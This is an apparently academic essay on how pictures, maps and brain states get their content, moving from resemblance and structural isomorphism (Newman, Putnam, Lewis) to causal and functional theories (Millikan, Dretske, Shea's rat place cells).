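*Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (Hawkins, Sano and colleagues, 2021) tested how people combine likeness with what they know of each other. The researchers recruited 69 pairs to play a drawing game online. On each turn, both players saw the same four chairs, chosen to look alike. Only the sketcher knew which chair was the target, and had up to 30 seconds to draw it with a mouse. The viewer tried to pick it out as soon as possible, and then both learned whether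 the choice was right. Each pair drew each of four chairs eight times during the game, and another four, the controls, only at the beginning and the end.

The first time a sketcher drew a chair, viewers picked the right one 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The players had little shared history yet, so viewers must have relied mostly on the drawing's likeness to the chair. Over the game, accuracy rose by 14.5 percentage points for the repeated chairs and by 7.1 points for the controls. Practice at the game therefore seems to explain about half of the improvement, and the rest came from having drawn that chair before. Sketchers also used fewer strokes, and viewers' average response time fell from 10.9 seconds to 5.84.

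The researchers then asked 223 people who had not played the game to pick out the chairs from the drawings. One group saw a single pair's drawings in their original order, while the other saw four drawings from each of ten pairs. Accuracy rose by 15.8 points in the first group and 5.6 points in the second. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new drawings, the increases were 15 and 6.6 points. Someone who has seen a sketcher's earlier, fuller drawings can tell that a lone half-circle is the top of a chair's backrest, even though it looks little like a chair.

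The players built their conventions from the most useful likenesses, so history alone did not determine which scribble came to stand for which chair. Hawkins and colleagues tested this by recruiting another 65 pairs to play and asking other people to mark the parts of each chair that distinguished it from its rivals. As the drawings of the repeated chairs became sparser, they concentrated more on those parts than the control drawings did. For example, a folding chair in one set had a seat much like the others but an unusual back and legs, so a sketcher would do better to keep the back and drop the seat.

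The experiment is better evidence about what reveals a drawing's meaning than about what determines it. The researchers told the sketcher which chair to draw, and that instruction made the sketch a drawing of that chair, whether or not anyone could recognize it. Viewers also knew that every sketch depicted one of the four chairs in front of them, which removed most of the difficulties Goodman raised. They would have been very unlikely to score 76% if they had needed to work out whether the marks were a picture at all, or whether they depicted a chair or, say, the idea of sitting down.

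Even so, likeness can reveal a good deal without any agreement between artist and viewer. Hawkins and colleagues cite studies in which infants, chimpanzees and adults from places with no tradition of picture-making recognised line drawings of familiar objects. They also cite a study in which a neural network trained only on photographs could recognise simple drawings. These results would be hard to explain if seeing a drawing as a dog depended mostly on learned conventions. Goodman held that similarity varies with culture, and no doubt it does to some extent.

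### Pictures in the brain

The appeal to intention works for drawings because the people who make and look at them already have thoughts, so it cannot explain how thoughts get their content. Cummins considers applying a theory like Grice's to mental representations, which would require some part of the mind to use them with the intention of communicating something to another part. There is no reason to believe that parts of the mind have intentions, and if they did, we would still need to explain what those intentions were about.

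Use that involves no intention may do better at settling what a representation means. Cummins imagines a machine that names colours by finding the plastic chip that best matches a target and displaying the colour word printed on it. A round blue chip is like blue things in colour and like wheels in shape, so likeness alone does not decide whether it stands for blue or for round. The chip stands for blue if the machine is built to detect only colour, but would stand for round if the machine detected only shape. Goodman said that the relevant respect of likeness had to come from elsewhere, and here the machine's construction supplies it without a viewer.

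Cummins also concludes that the chip's likeness to blue things is just one way to make the machine work. The machine must display "blue" when, and only when, the target is blue. A grey chip would serve as well, provided that blue targets and nothing else caused the machine to select it. This conclusion is right for a machine that only attaches labels, but it is less clear for one that uses its representations to work out something new, as a navigator does by measuring a distance on a chart. If the distances on the chart were wrong, the navigator's answers would be wrong too.

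The brain contains something like a chart of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex. In the early 1980s, Roger Tootell and colleagues showed monkeys a pattern of rings and spokes while a radioactive form of sugar built up in the most active cells. When they examined the cortex afterwards, they found the pattern laid out in the tissue, stretched because the centre of vision takes up far more room there than the edges.

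The brain does contain real likenesses, and Cummins is too quick to dismiss them. But the pattern in the cortex resembles the image on the retina, and a cat and a good photograph of a cat can cast the same image, so the resemblance doesn't settle which of them the pattern represents. The layout may also not matter to the monkey. Suppose a surgeon could move every cell in the area to a new place while keeping all its connections intact. The rings and spokes would be gone, but signals would presumably pass from cell to cell much as before, so the monkey should see as well as ever. Scientists can use the layout to tell what the monkey was looking at, and it may reduce wiring by keeping cells that work together close to each other, but neither fact makes it the source of what the cells represent.

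The psychologists Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for decades over a similar question about mental images. In one of Kosslyn's best-known experiments, from 1978, people memorised a map of a fictional island, then imagined looking at one landmark and moving their attention to another. They took longer when the landmarks were further apart on the map. Kosslyn inferred that a mental image preserves distances, much as a picture does, and that the mind scans across it.

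Pylyshyn thought the scanning times reflected people's knowledge that it takes longer to look across a larger distance. Someone told to imagine scanning a map would therefore imagine longer scans taking more time. He reported that when people shifted their attention to another place on the map without having to imagine scanning across it, the distance did not affect how long they took. The scanning times are therefore weak evidence that images have a spatial layout, though this result does not prove that they lack one.

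In 1999, Kosslyn and his colleagues reported that magnetic pulses directed at the primary visual cortex slowed people down when they compared striped patterns, whether they were looking at the patterns or remembering them. This is evidence that the area contributes to imagery, although some patients with damage to it can still form images. It is not direct evidence that the area's layout contributes, because the area could be necessary for the task due to how its cells are connected, even if its resemblance to the retina is irrelevant, as in the case of the surgeon.

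Kosslyn thought that a mental image need not be physically laid out like a picture. He compared it to an array in a computer, whose cells may be scattered across the memory chips. Two cells count as neighbours because the program treats them that way, and a program with different rules could interpret the same memory as a different picture.

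## What a matching pattern of relations leaves undecided

An array can match the scene it stores without looking like it. Its cells may be scattered across a computer's memory, as long as the cells that the program treats as neighbours stand for places that are next to each other. This is structural resemblance, a match between relations instead of a likeness between individual items. It avoids several of the objections to inner pictures, because a brain can have it without containing anything red, round or furry.

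In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave the idea its modern name, second-order isomorphism. They argued that psychologists should look for a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal representations, rather than between a single object and its representation. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a taste. Shepard and Chipman asked people to judge how alike American states are in shape, sometimes from outlines and sometimes from the names alone, and the two sets of judgments had much the same pattern. So people's memories of the shapes seem to preserve the relations among them, whatever form the memories take in the brain.

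Wittgenstein proposed something similar for language in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He thought that a sentence pictures a state of affairs because its elements are arranged in the same way as the things they stand for. In one of his examples, a gramophone record shares a structure with the music, although the groove doesn't resemble it in other ways. In an earlier notebook he mentions a court in Paris that used dolls to represent a motor accident. The arrangement of the dolls could show where each person had been standing, but only to people who knew which doll stood for whom. Wittgenstein allowed for this by counting the correlations between a picture's elements and things as part of what makes it a picture. Someone who looks inside a brain isn't given these correlations and can only hope to work them out from the arrangement.

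### When two structures are the same

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains sameness of structure with a map of acquaintances. Each person in a group is represented by a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever the two people know each other. The dots don't look like people, and being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone, but the map and the group have the same structure.

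To put this formally, let A be the set of people and R the relation of being acquainted, and let B be the set of dots and S the relation of being joined by a line. An isomorphism is a function f that pairs each person with exactly one dot, and each dot with exactly one person, such that for all a and b in A:

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

The words "exactly when" exclude two kinds of mistake, a missing line between acquaintances and a line between strangers.

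Isomorphism, like ordinary likeness, is symmetric and reflexive, so it can't be all there is to representation. The Duke resembles his portrait but does not depict it. Isomorphism also has trouble accounting for error, as likeness does. If whoever draws the map forgets one line, the map is no longer isomorphic to the group, but it may happen to be isomorphic to a group of people in the next street. We would still call it a slightly wrong map of the first group rather than a perfect map of the second. A defender of isomorphism could settle for an approximate match, but would then have to explain why the map is about the group it matches badly.

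Perhaps something else makes a set of states into representations, and structure only has to determine what each one stands for. This more modest proposal partly succeeds.

### Twelve symbols in a ring

Suppose an engineer opens a device and finds twelve symbols linked in a ring. She knows that they stand for the hours on a clock face and that linked symbols stand for neighbouring hours, but she does not know which symbol stands for which hour.

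If she ignored the links, she could match the twelve symbols to the twelve hours in 12 × 11 × … × 1 = 479,001,600 ways. The links are extremely good evidence because they exclude nearly all of these. She can still match the first symbol to any hour, but one of its neighbours must then go with either the hour before or the hour after, and that choice fixes the rest. So only 12 × 2 = 24 matches preserve neighbourhood, or one in 19,958,400.

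The 24 matches remain because the ring is symmetrical. If the engineer turned it by any number of places, or flipped it over, neighbours would still be neighbours. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement an automorphism, which *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) defines as a structure-preserving mapping from a structure to itself. Leaving everything in place is also an automorphism. If a structure has any others, several matches fit it equally well, and the links give the engineer no reason to prefer one.

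She needs information from outside the ring. If she learns which symbol stands for twelve o'clock, 2 matches remain, because the hours could run either way round from there. Also learning which symbol stands for six would not help, since six is opposite twelve in both matches. A second label for any other hour, such as three, would leave 1 match. If each link had been an arrow from one hour to the next, there would have been only 12 matches at the start, and one label would have been enough.

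The engineer needed only two labels, but she also knew from the start that the symbols stood for hours. If she hadn't known that, the links would have fit the months just as well, since December is next to January. They would also have fit the twelve pitch classes of Western music, the notes from C up to B regardless of octave, since C follows B.

Even knowing that the symbols stand for notes would not settle which note each one stands for, because musicians arrange the notes in two different rings. Neighbours are one semitone apart in the first ring, like C and C sharp, and seven semitones apart in the second, the circle of fifths, like C and G. Two steps from C lead to D in both rings, and the rings agree on every second symbol all the way round. The engineer could therefore label C, D, E, F sharp, G sharp and A sharp correctly and still not know whether the symbol between C and D stood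 for C sharp or G. To decide, she would have to find out whether each link stands for one semitone or seven.

### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world but not its qualities. For example, someone who hears notes of different pitches can infer that the stimuli reaching the ear differ and form a series corresponding to pitch, without knowing what the stimuli are like in themselves. Newman compared this knowledge of the unperceived world to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

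Newman objected that if we knew only the world's structure, we would know almost nothing about the world. We would know that there is a relation R with respect to which the world has structure W, but nothing else about R. Such a relation provably exists on any collection with the right number of members.

Let B be a set of n things on which a relation S has the structure W, and let A be any other set of n things. Because the two sets are the same size, there is a one-to-one function f from A onto B. We can define a relation R on A so that R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds. This definition makes f an isomorphism, so A has the structure W under R, whatever its members are.

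Newman describes a society of four people in which each knows exactly two of the others, so that acquaintance arranges them in a ring. We can also arrange a teapot, the Moon, a sparrow and the Eiffel Tower in a ring by defining a relation R that holds between the teapot and the Moon, the Moon and the sparrow, the sparrow and the tower, and the tower and the teapot, in either order, and between no other pairs. Four objects make sixteen ordered pairs, including the pair of each object with itself. If any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, each pair can be included or left out, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among the four objects.

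Saying that the world has a certain structure under some relation or other therefore tells us only how many things it contains. Newman thought this could not be right as an account of physics. He took the question of whether matter consists of atoms to be about structure. Roughly, the question is whether the world divides into groups that we can first describe one by one and then treat as single points, as we do with stations on a map of the London Underground. Physicists had to answer it by looking at evidence, not by counting things.

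Russell wrote to Newman that Newman's paper made it obvious that his own claims were "either false or trivial". He said he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events could be next to each other in space and time, and so had never meant that we know only structure. But according to Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, he never explained how, on his theory, we could know about such a relation. The printed letter may also misstate his view, since Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that it is missing a crucial "not".

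Newman's result resembles Goodman's count of shared properties, and a similar objection applies to both. Being either a cup or a moth hardly counts as a property, and a list of pairs such as the Moon and a sparrow hardly counts as a relation. Newman considered this objection. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between, and he showed that excluding fictitious relations doesn't help. Suppose that four objects are named a, α, β and γ. The relation of having names from different alphabets connects a to each of the other three and connects no other pair. This relation is unimportant but not fictitious, and Newman thought that we could contrive something similar for any structure. Russell would therefore have needed to exclude unimportant relations, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about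 them is which things they connect.

His objection is less damaging to a scientist studying a brain than it was to Russell. The scientist can specify a relation among brain cells, such as how strongly one excites another, and a relation among places, such as distance, before checking whether the two match. If they match, she has discovered something, because they might not have. But she chose both relations using what she already knew about cells and places, and someone who claims that structure alone gives the cells their meaning can't rely on that choice. Demopoulos and Friedman stress that the problem arises even after we have settled which things we are talking about, as it does with the two rings of notes.

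### Putnam's permutations

Putnam argued in the late 1970s that a whole language, with its many sentences, leaves no less undecided than a diagram of links. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates it with three words and five objects, though three objects are enough.

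Suppose the world contains only a cat named Nana, a dog named Rex, and a mat with Nana on it. We can construct a deviant interpretation of the language by replacing Nana with Rex, Rex with the mat, and the mat with Nana wherever they appear in the usual interpretation of a word.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | Nana | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the mat |
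| "the mat" | the mat | Nana |
| "is a cat" | true of Nana only | true of Rex only |
| "is a dog" | true of Rex only | true of the mat only |
| "is on" | relates Nana to the mat | relates Rex to Nana |

"Nana is a cat" is still true, because "Nana" now refers to Rex and "is a cat" is now true of Rex. "Nana is on the mat" is still true, because "the mat" now refers to Nana and "is on" now relates Rex to Nana. "Rex is on the mat" is still false, because "Rex" now refers to the mat and "is on" still does not relate the mat to Nana.

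The same goes for every other sentence. If p is the permutation, an object x falls under a word on the usual interpretation exactly when p(x) falls under it on the new one, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts. "Every" and "some" still cover the same three objects, because p only shuffles them. Three objects have six permutations, one of which leaves everything in place, so five deviant interpretations make exactly the same sentences true as the usual one.

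These interpretations do not depend on symmetry. The engineer kept the neighbourhood relation fixed and was left with 24 matches because the ring looked the same after a turn or a flip. Nana, Rex and the mat are not arranged symmetrically. The permutation works because it reinterprets "is on" along with the names, so it would work just as well in a bigger and more irregular world.

The interpretations might give the same sentence different truth values if things were different, for example if Nana got off the mat. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam constructed a version that avoids this. If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, he lets "cat" apply to cherries and "mat" to trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats as usual. In all other circumstances, he chooses referents that make "A cat is on a mat" false. The sentence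 is therefore true exactly when a cat is on a mat, even though "cat" often applies to cherries.

As PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains, Putnam used the absurd result that "cat" might refer to cherries as an argument against metaphysical realism, which in his sense includes the view that even an ideal theory might be false. Lewis thought the mistake was instead the assumption that our words refer to whatever would make our theories come out true.

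We can introduce a few words at a time by describing what they refer to. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and the name will refer to that person because "murder" and the other words in the description already refer to something. But if we try to introduce every word in the language this way at once, we have no old words to rely on, and almost any world with enough things in it will make our whole theory true. Lewis inferred that something besides our theories must limit what our words refer to.

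Many philosophers would say that causation determines what a word refers to, and that "cat" refers to cats partly because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that a theory about causes is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" like any other word. Lewis replied, correctly it seems, that referents must actually have the right causal connection to our words, not that our sentences about causes must come out true. Similarly, a drunk driver doesn't comply with a law requiring drivers to be sober just because we can interpret "sober" in a way that makes it true of him. But Lewis also concedes that the pattern among our sentences does not determine what they are about.

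### Natural relations

Lewis himself preferred a constraint on the referents. He thought that some things and classes are more natural than others because they reflect real similarities and differences. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of negative charge, which by Lewis's standards is far more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. He thought we could still refer to unnatural things, and did so himself with an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. But he thought that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one whose referents are more natural, and that we have to balance this against making our theories come out true.

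In a world with many cats, a random permutation would make "cat" apply to a jumble of shoes, clouds and sparrows, so Lewis can reject it. A systematic swap of cats for cherries is harder to reject, because cherries are also a natural kind. But "purrs" would then have to apply to whichever cherries had replaced the purring cats, and those cherries might have nothing else in common. The same is true of every other word for something cats do. Lewis can reject this interpretation too, because he judges the referents of all the words together.

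Rudolf Carnap had already tried to solve a version of Newman's problem in this way in 1928. He considered only relations he called founded, roughly those that are natural and that we can experience, and suggested treating this notion as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman agree with Newman, and think it absurd to count the notion as logic. Lewis is in a better position because he left it to physics to discover which properties are the most natural, and offered mass and charge as likely examples. On his view, a property such as being a cat is less natural because it takes longer to define in terms of the properties physics discovers.

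However, this makes naturalness a fact about the world, not about the form of the symbols. Lewis said explicitly that the constraint does not depend on the speech or thought of the people who refer. He also thought it made little difference that Putnam had discussed words instead of thoughts. He would have preferred to start with the content of thoughts and then move to language, but he expected the same problem to arise for thoughts.

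Naturalness would let the engineer ignore the possibility that her twelve symbols stand for a teapot, the Moon and ten other unrelated things. But hours and months seem about equally natural. So do the two rings of notes, since a semitone is the smallest step on a piano and a fifth corresponds to a simple ratio of frequencies, close to three to two. Clockwise is also no more natural than anticlockwise. Lewis accepted that his constraint would leave moderate indeterminacy, but a device that might equally be about hours or months has rather more than that.

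### Structures without symmetry

The engineer's 24 matches all came from the symmetry of the ring, so one could try to remove that symmetry by adding structure. Suppose the symbols stand for months, and the device also marks those with 31 days as long and the other five as short. Only 2 of the 24 matches now fit. One is correct, and the other reverses the order of the months, swapping January with July, February with June and December with August. If the device has a third mark for February, the shortest month, only the correct match fits, and the engineer no longer needs a separate label for any symbol.

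Large structures often have no symmetry. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that a large network with randomly placed links almost certainly has none. This makes it much more plausible that someone could match the parts of a brain or artificial network to parts of the world by structure alone, and researchers have tried.

But even if a structure has no symmetry, and so matches a given set of things under given relations in only one way, it might also match a different subject. The piano keys from F up to the next E run white, black, white, black, white, black, white, white, black, white, black, white. The months from January to December follow the same pattern, with long months in place of white keys and short months in place of black ones. So a ring that distinguishes only long from short could just as well be about the keyboard. A separate mark for February would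 count against that reading, because no black key stands out from the other four in a similar way.

The engineer can use this evidence only because she knows something about keyboards and thought to consider months. She also has to assume that the February mark stands for a difference worth marking. By Newman's argument, there is always some property that F sharp has and the other black keys lack, if only because we can define one. To say that such a property does not count, she would have to appeal to something like Lewis's naturalness.

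Another example is the adding device described in *How to think about mental content* (Egan, 2014). We can assign a number to each of its physical states so that going into the state for n and then the state for m always causes it to go into the state for n + m. We can't rearrange the whole numbers from zero upwards and keep all their sums correct. Zero has to stay in place because adding it changes nothing, and one has to stay because every larger number is a sum of ones. But the even numbers have the same pattern of sums as the whole series, so we can double every assignment. A step that meant 2 + 3 = 5 then means 4 + 6 = 10, which is also correct. If the device could multiply as well, we could rule out the doubling, since 2 × 3 is 6 but 4 × 6 is not 12. We still wouldn't know what the device was counting, such as sheep or coins.

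Egan observes that "mappings are cheap", which is why many theorists look for a stronger relation between a representation and what it represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes the same point about structural correspondence. If structural correspondence were enough by itself for representation, any structure would count as a representation, and what it represented would be radically indeterminate. Philosophers who base mental representation on structure therefore usually add that the system must use the correspondence, in a way that explains how the system succeeds at some task.

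## What cause and use add to matching structure

The engineer with the ring of twelve symbols could watch the device at work instead of studying the links. If a new symbol lights up every hour, the ring is probably about hours rather than months or notes. If the device rings a lunch bell whenever one particular symbol lights up, she can guess which hour that symbol stands for. She would be using what causes a state and what the system does with it. Many philosophers think that facts like these also give mental states their content, and they use such facts to choose one mapping from the many that structure allows.

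According to Egan, such theories have to describe the relation between a state and its content without using the notions they set out to explain, such as meaning or reference. They also have to allow a state to be wrong, which they often fail to do.

### Causes and mistakes

If an internal state stands for whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and they often illustrate it with a simplified frog. A certain cell in the frog's retina fires, usually because a fly is passing a particular spot, and the frog shoots its tongue there. A small dark pellet on the end of a wire sets off the same cell. We would like to say that the frog has made a mistake. But if the cell stands for whatever makes it fire, it stands for flies or pellets, so firing at a pellet is correct. The same reasoning applies to anything else that sets off the cell.

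It doesn't help to look for whatever the firing predicts best. Let R be the firing of the cell, F the presence of a fly and B the presence of a pellet. Then

P(F or B | R) ≥ P(F | R),

because whenever there is a fly, there is a fly or a pellet. The longer list always does at least as well. The pattern of light on the retina would probably do better still, since flies and pellets affect the cell only by way of that pattern, but the frog can't eat a pattern of light.

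Some signs can't be wrong. One of Egan's examples is tree rings, which indicate a tree's age. If a tree grew two rings in one year, a forester who counted them might get its age wrong, but the tree would not have made a mistake. Fred Dretske, one of the main defenders of causal theories, thought that a system has something close to meaning only if it can get things wrong.

Fodor tried to explain error using causes alone. Someone who sees a cow on a dark night may think it is a horse. Fodor argued in 1987 that cows can cause this thought only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, but someone with sharper eyes could stop mistaking cows for horses and still recognise horses. So the thought is about horses. This account is plausible for many human mistakes, but it doesn't fit the frog. The frog's eye responds to flies and pellets in the same way, so a frog that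 stopped responding to pellets would also stop responding to flies. Fodor could accept this and say that the cell in the frog's eye stands for small dark moving things, but then a frog that snaps at a pellet is not mistaken.

### What a state is for

A state that has a function can fail to perform it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but nobody would call a heart defective for pumping silently. The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses history to distinguish a device's functions from its other effects. Bar-On's *Summary Notes* on Millikan's book *Beyond Concepts* (2017) defines a device's proper functions, roughly, as the effects that explain why selection has retained the device and why it goes on being copied. A device can acquire a function late. The anhinga, a fishing bird, spreads its wings to cast a shadow in which it can see minnows more easily. Wings did not evolve for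 this, but casting the shadow is now one of their functions.

Frogs have their tongue mechanism because it caught flies for their ancestors. Millikan holds that a representation is accurate if it corresponds to the world in the way that the mechanisms using it require. The tongue mechanism requires something edible at the right spot, so the frog misrepresents a pellet when it snaps at one, no matter how often experimenters dangle pellets in front of it. A representation's content need not be its usual cause. A prey animal's alarm may represent a predator even if nearly all the rustles that trigger it are harmless, because the habit of bolting survived thanks to the rare occasions when its ancestors did face a predator. Dretske applied a similar idea to learning. If an animal learns to act on an inner state because of what the state indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating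 it.

Fodor objected that if all the small black things in the frog's past were flies, we can't use natural selection to determine whether the cell stands for flies or for small black things. One can reply that selection is a causal process, and frogs survived because what they swallowed was nourishing, not because it was black. This seems a good answer to Fodor, but it doesn't settle whether the cell means "fly" or "flying food", since either would explain the frogs' survival about equally well.

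Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimus are a more awkward case. Attracted by the red of the setting sun, they climb hills at dusk, which keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. If content depends on what helped a creature's ancestors to survive, the state that sends a kimu uphill means something like "no snorfs this way". Pietroski thinks the state must be about redness, because snorfs have no effect on it and a living kimu may never have met one. Perhaps we agree with him only because we imagine the kimus enjoying the sunset. The answer is less obvious for a creature with no more of a mental life than the frog's tongue reflex.

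### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett and Haugeland apply the idea of function to an American soft-drink machine. A device in the machine enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. It also enters Q for some metal slugs, and it sometimes rejects a good quarter. A physicist could predict which slugs will produce Q as reliably as she could for quarters, so nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs. Dennett and Haugeland conclude that only the intentions of the people who design, own and use the machine make it a mistake for the device to enter Q when someone inserts a slug.

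Suppose someone ships a US vending machine to Panama. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. People can easily tell the coins apart by their designs, but a standard vending machine can't, so it goes into the same state for both. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa, and in Panama it makes one when it accepts a US quarter. An engineer who took the machine apart in each country would find the same parts doing the same things, and couldn't tell from them which coin the machine was wrong to accept.

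It is not obvious when the change takes place. Dennett and Haugeland follow Millikan and say it depends on whether someone selected the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose it for this ability, it is correct the first time it accepts one, even if its internal counter still records over a million American quarters. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will be correct once people notice the machine is useful and put it to work.

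The machine's states still get their meaning from people, but natural selection gave the frog's cell a function without intending anything, and nobody has to read the cell. Philosophers disagree about how far this settles what the cell's activity means. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a man called Jones, who is used to horses, waking up on a planet that has only schmorses, which just a few trained biologists could distinguish from horses. He looks out of the window at one. Fodor and Dretske would say there is a fact about whether Jones wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse. Dennett thinks Jones is like the machine in Panama, in that we can apply the same practical rules to both and there is no deeper fact for the rules to get right or wrong.

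### A card that steers a car

The coin machine is either in state Q or not, so its state has little structure, while a map has a lot. Cummins criticised theories based on similarity in 1989, but he later came to think that structure gives a representation its content. *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (Simms, 2004) describes his 1996 view, on which content is intrinsic to a representation and does not depend on how a system uses it.

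One of Cummins's examples from that year is a car that gets through a maze without detecting the walls. As the car moves, cog wheels on the rear axle pull a card through the car. A pin in the card's slit steers the wheels, so the car turns right where the slit goes right. If the slit matches the maze, the car gets through without hitting the walls.

The same car would crash in a maze of a different shape, even though neither the card nor the way the car uses it had changed. Cummins distinguishes a representation's content from its target, which is what the system is using it to represent. The shape of the slit determines the content, the target is the maze the car is in, and an error is a mismatch between the two. This explains error better than a theory on which a card is about whatever it matches, but it relies on use to determine the target. The slit would match any other maze of the same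 shape equally well, so which maze the card is a guide to depends on where someone has put the car.

Dretske, as Egan quotes him, wanted a theory of representation to explain how content "gets its hands on the steering wheel" and so affects behaviour. It is hard to see how content that depends on evolutionary history could do this, because what happened to a frog's ancestors isn't what moves its tongue now. The slit in the card does turn the wheels, which is a point in favour of structure.

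Simms thinks structure can't do everything representations have to do. He argues that representations that don't resemble what they represent are better for abstract properties, for combining with other representations and for keeping track of individuals. For example, someone who has had a friend for thirty years needs to recognise her as the same person even though her hair, job and address have changed. An inner label for her could stay the same throughout, whereas an inner likeness would have to change with her. Simms concludes that minds probably use both kinds of representation.

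Other philosophers, such as Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, base content on matching structure, but only where the system uses the match. A thermostat can illustrate this. It contains a metal strip that bends further as the air gets warmer, so the order of the curvatures matches the order of the temperatures. It also matches the order of anything else that goes up and down, such as a share price. But the thermostat uses the strip to turn the heating on and off, which affects the temperature of the room and not share prices. Once this use establishes that the strip represents temperature, the structure can indicate which curvatures stand for higher temperatures. Order alone still wouldn't tell us which curvature means 20 degrees, since we could add five degrees to every reading and keep the order. For that, we need to know what causes each curvature, or at what point the heating comes on.

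Even Millikan, who relies on selection, gives structure a role. Bar-On reports that Millikan borrows a definition of a representation as "a functioning homomorphism". Like an isomorphism, a homomorphism preserves relations, but it can map two vehicles to the same thing.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, describe structural similarity as a "fuel of success". They use an interventionist account of causation, in which, roughly, one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. The match between slit and maze is causally relevant in this sense because replacing the card with one whose slit is slightly different would make the car start hitting the walls.

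### How a rat uses its map

In 2018 the philosopher Nicholas Shea set out conditions for a system to exploit a structure. The system's processing must be systematically sensitive to some relation among its inner states. That relation must match a relation in the world that matters to the system's tasks. And the match must help explain how the system performs those tasks.

These conditions exclude nearly all the matches that Newman's argument guarantees. In Shea's example, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the towns and mountains of India under some mapping. But nobody could have used the pebbles to find their way to Delhi, so the Survey of India was still worth carrying out.

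Shea's main example of a structure that an animal does exploit is in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. This is only covariation, and a rat could use it without using any relation between the cells, for example by learning to pull a lever whenever a certain cell fires. But cells for nearby places also tend to activate each other, even though the cells are not laid out in the brain like the places they respond to. When the rat is resting, the cells sometimes fire in sequences that follow routes it has taken before. Before it sets off, they may fire in a sequence that follows the route it is about to take, often to food. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat activates several sequences that end at the food and then follows the shortest one.

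On this account, each cell corresponds to a place, and the tendency of two cells to activate each other corresponds to how near their places are. The rat exploits the second correspondence by using the length of a sequence in its brain in place of the length of a route on the ground.

The rat's task also determines what counts as an error. Suppose an experimenter lengthens a corridor while the rat is asleep. The cells for the two ends still fire in quick succession, so the rat chooses the corridor over a path that is now shorter. Its map represents the two ends as closer together than they are. The map is wrong, rather than a correct map of the old corridor or of some other building, because the rat is using it to reach food in the building it is in.

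We can rule out rival mappings in a similar way. Differences in brightness between places might happen to match the links among the cells even more closely than distances do. Shea would still say the links represent distance, because distance directly affects how soon the rat gets to the food. He accepts that some indeterminacy remains. For instance, the rat's task may not settle whether its map represents absolute distances or only relative ones.

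The details of the rat's planning are less certain than the existence of place cells. The search probably runs across many cells at once, and Shea's argument depends on the rat using the links among them. If the sequences turned out not to affect where the rat went, the links would still match the distances but would not represent them by his standard.

### Does the structure do any work of its own?

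If the rat's tasks determine the mapping, use alone might explain what the representation means, with structure contributing nothing. That suspicion is justified for some simple detectors. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) considers crickets that listen for the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose a cell in the cricket's ear is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't, and fires 50 times as fast when it is on. Ultrasound has a much higher frequency than ordinary background noise. The cell's two states therefore match the two conditions outside, the difference in firing rate corresponds to the difference in sound frequency, and the cell helps the cricket escape. Critics such as Alex Morgan conclude that detectors are structural representations. If so, structure would add little to a theory based on causes and functions.

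Artiga thinks the critics and the defenders mean different things by "using a structure". A test suggested by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and by Shea helps separate the two meanings. We make the match between the relations better or worse and see whether the system does its job better or worse. Suppose a drug makes the cricket's cell fire 100 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, instead of 50 times. As long as the cell still comes on when, and only when, there is ultrasound, the cricket will escape as often as before. Its escape depends on the cell's two states, but not on the relation between them.

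The same goes for a light-sensitive cell that fires faster in brighter light. We could describe the cell with a list that matches each firing rate to a light level and an effect. If we shuffled the firing rates and changed the rest of the list to fit, the animal would do just as well. The layout of the visual cortex may fail the test too, if its only benefit is to save wiring.

The rat would pass this test. Suppose we rearranged the links among its place cells so that they no longer matched the distances between places, while each cell still fired in its usual place. The rat could still tell where it was, but it would choose worse routes. The change in structure explains this difference, since the rat would be using its cells in the same way as before. This seems to be the right reply to the objection. Similarly, a sailor's decision to use a chart for the Bristol Channel doesn't make the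 chart show the rocks in the right places.

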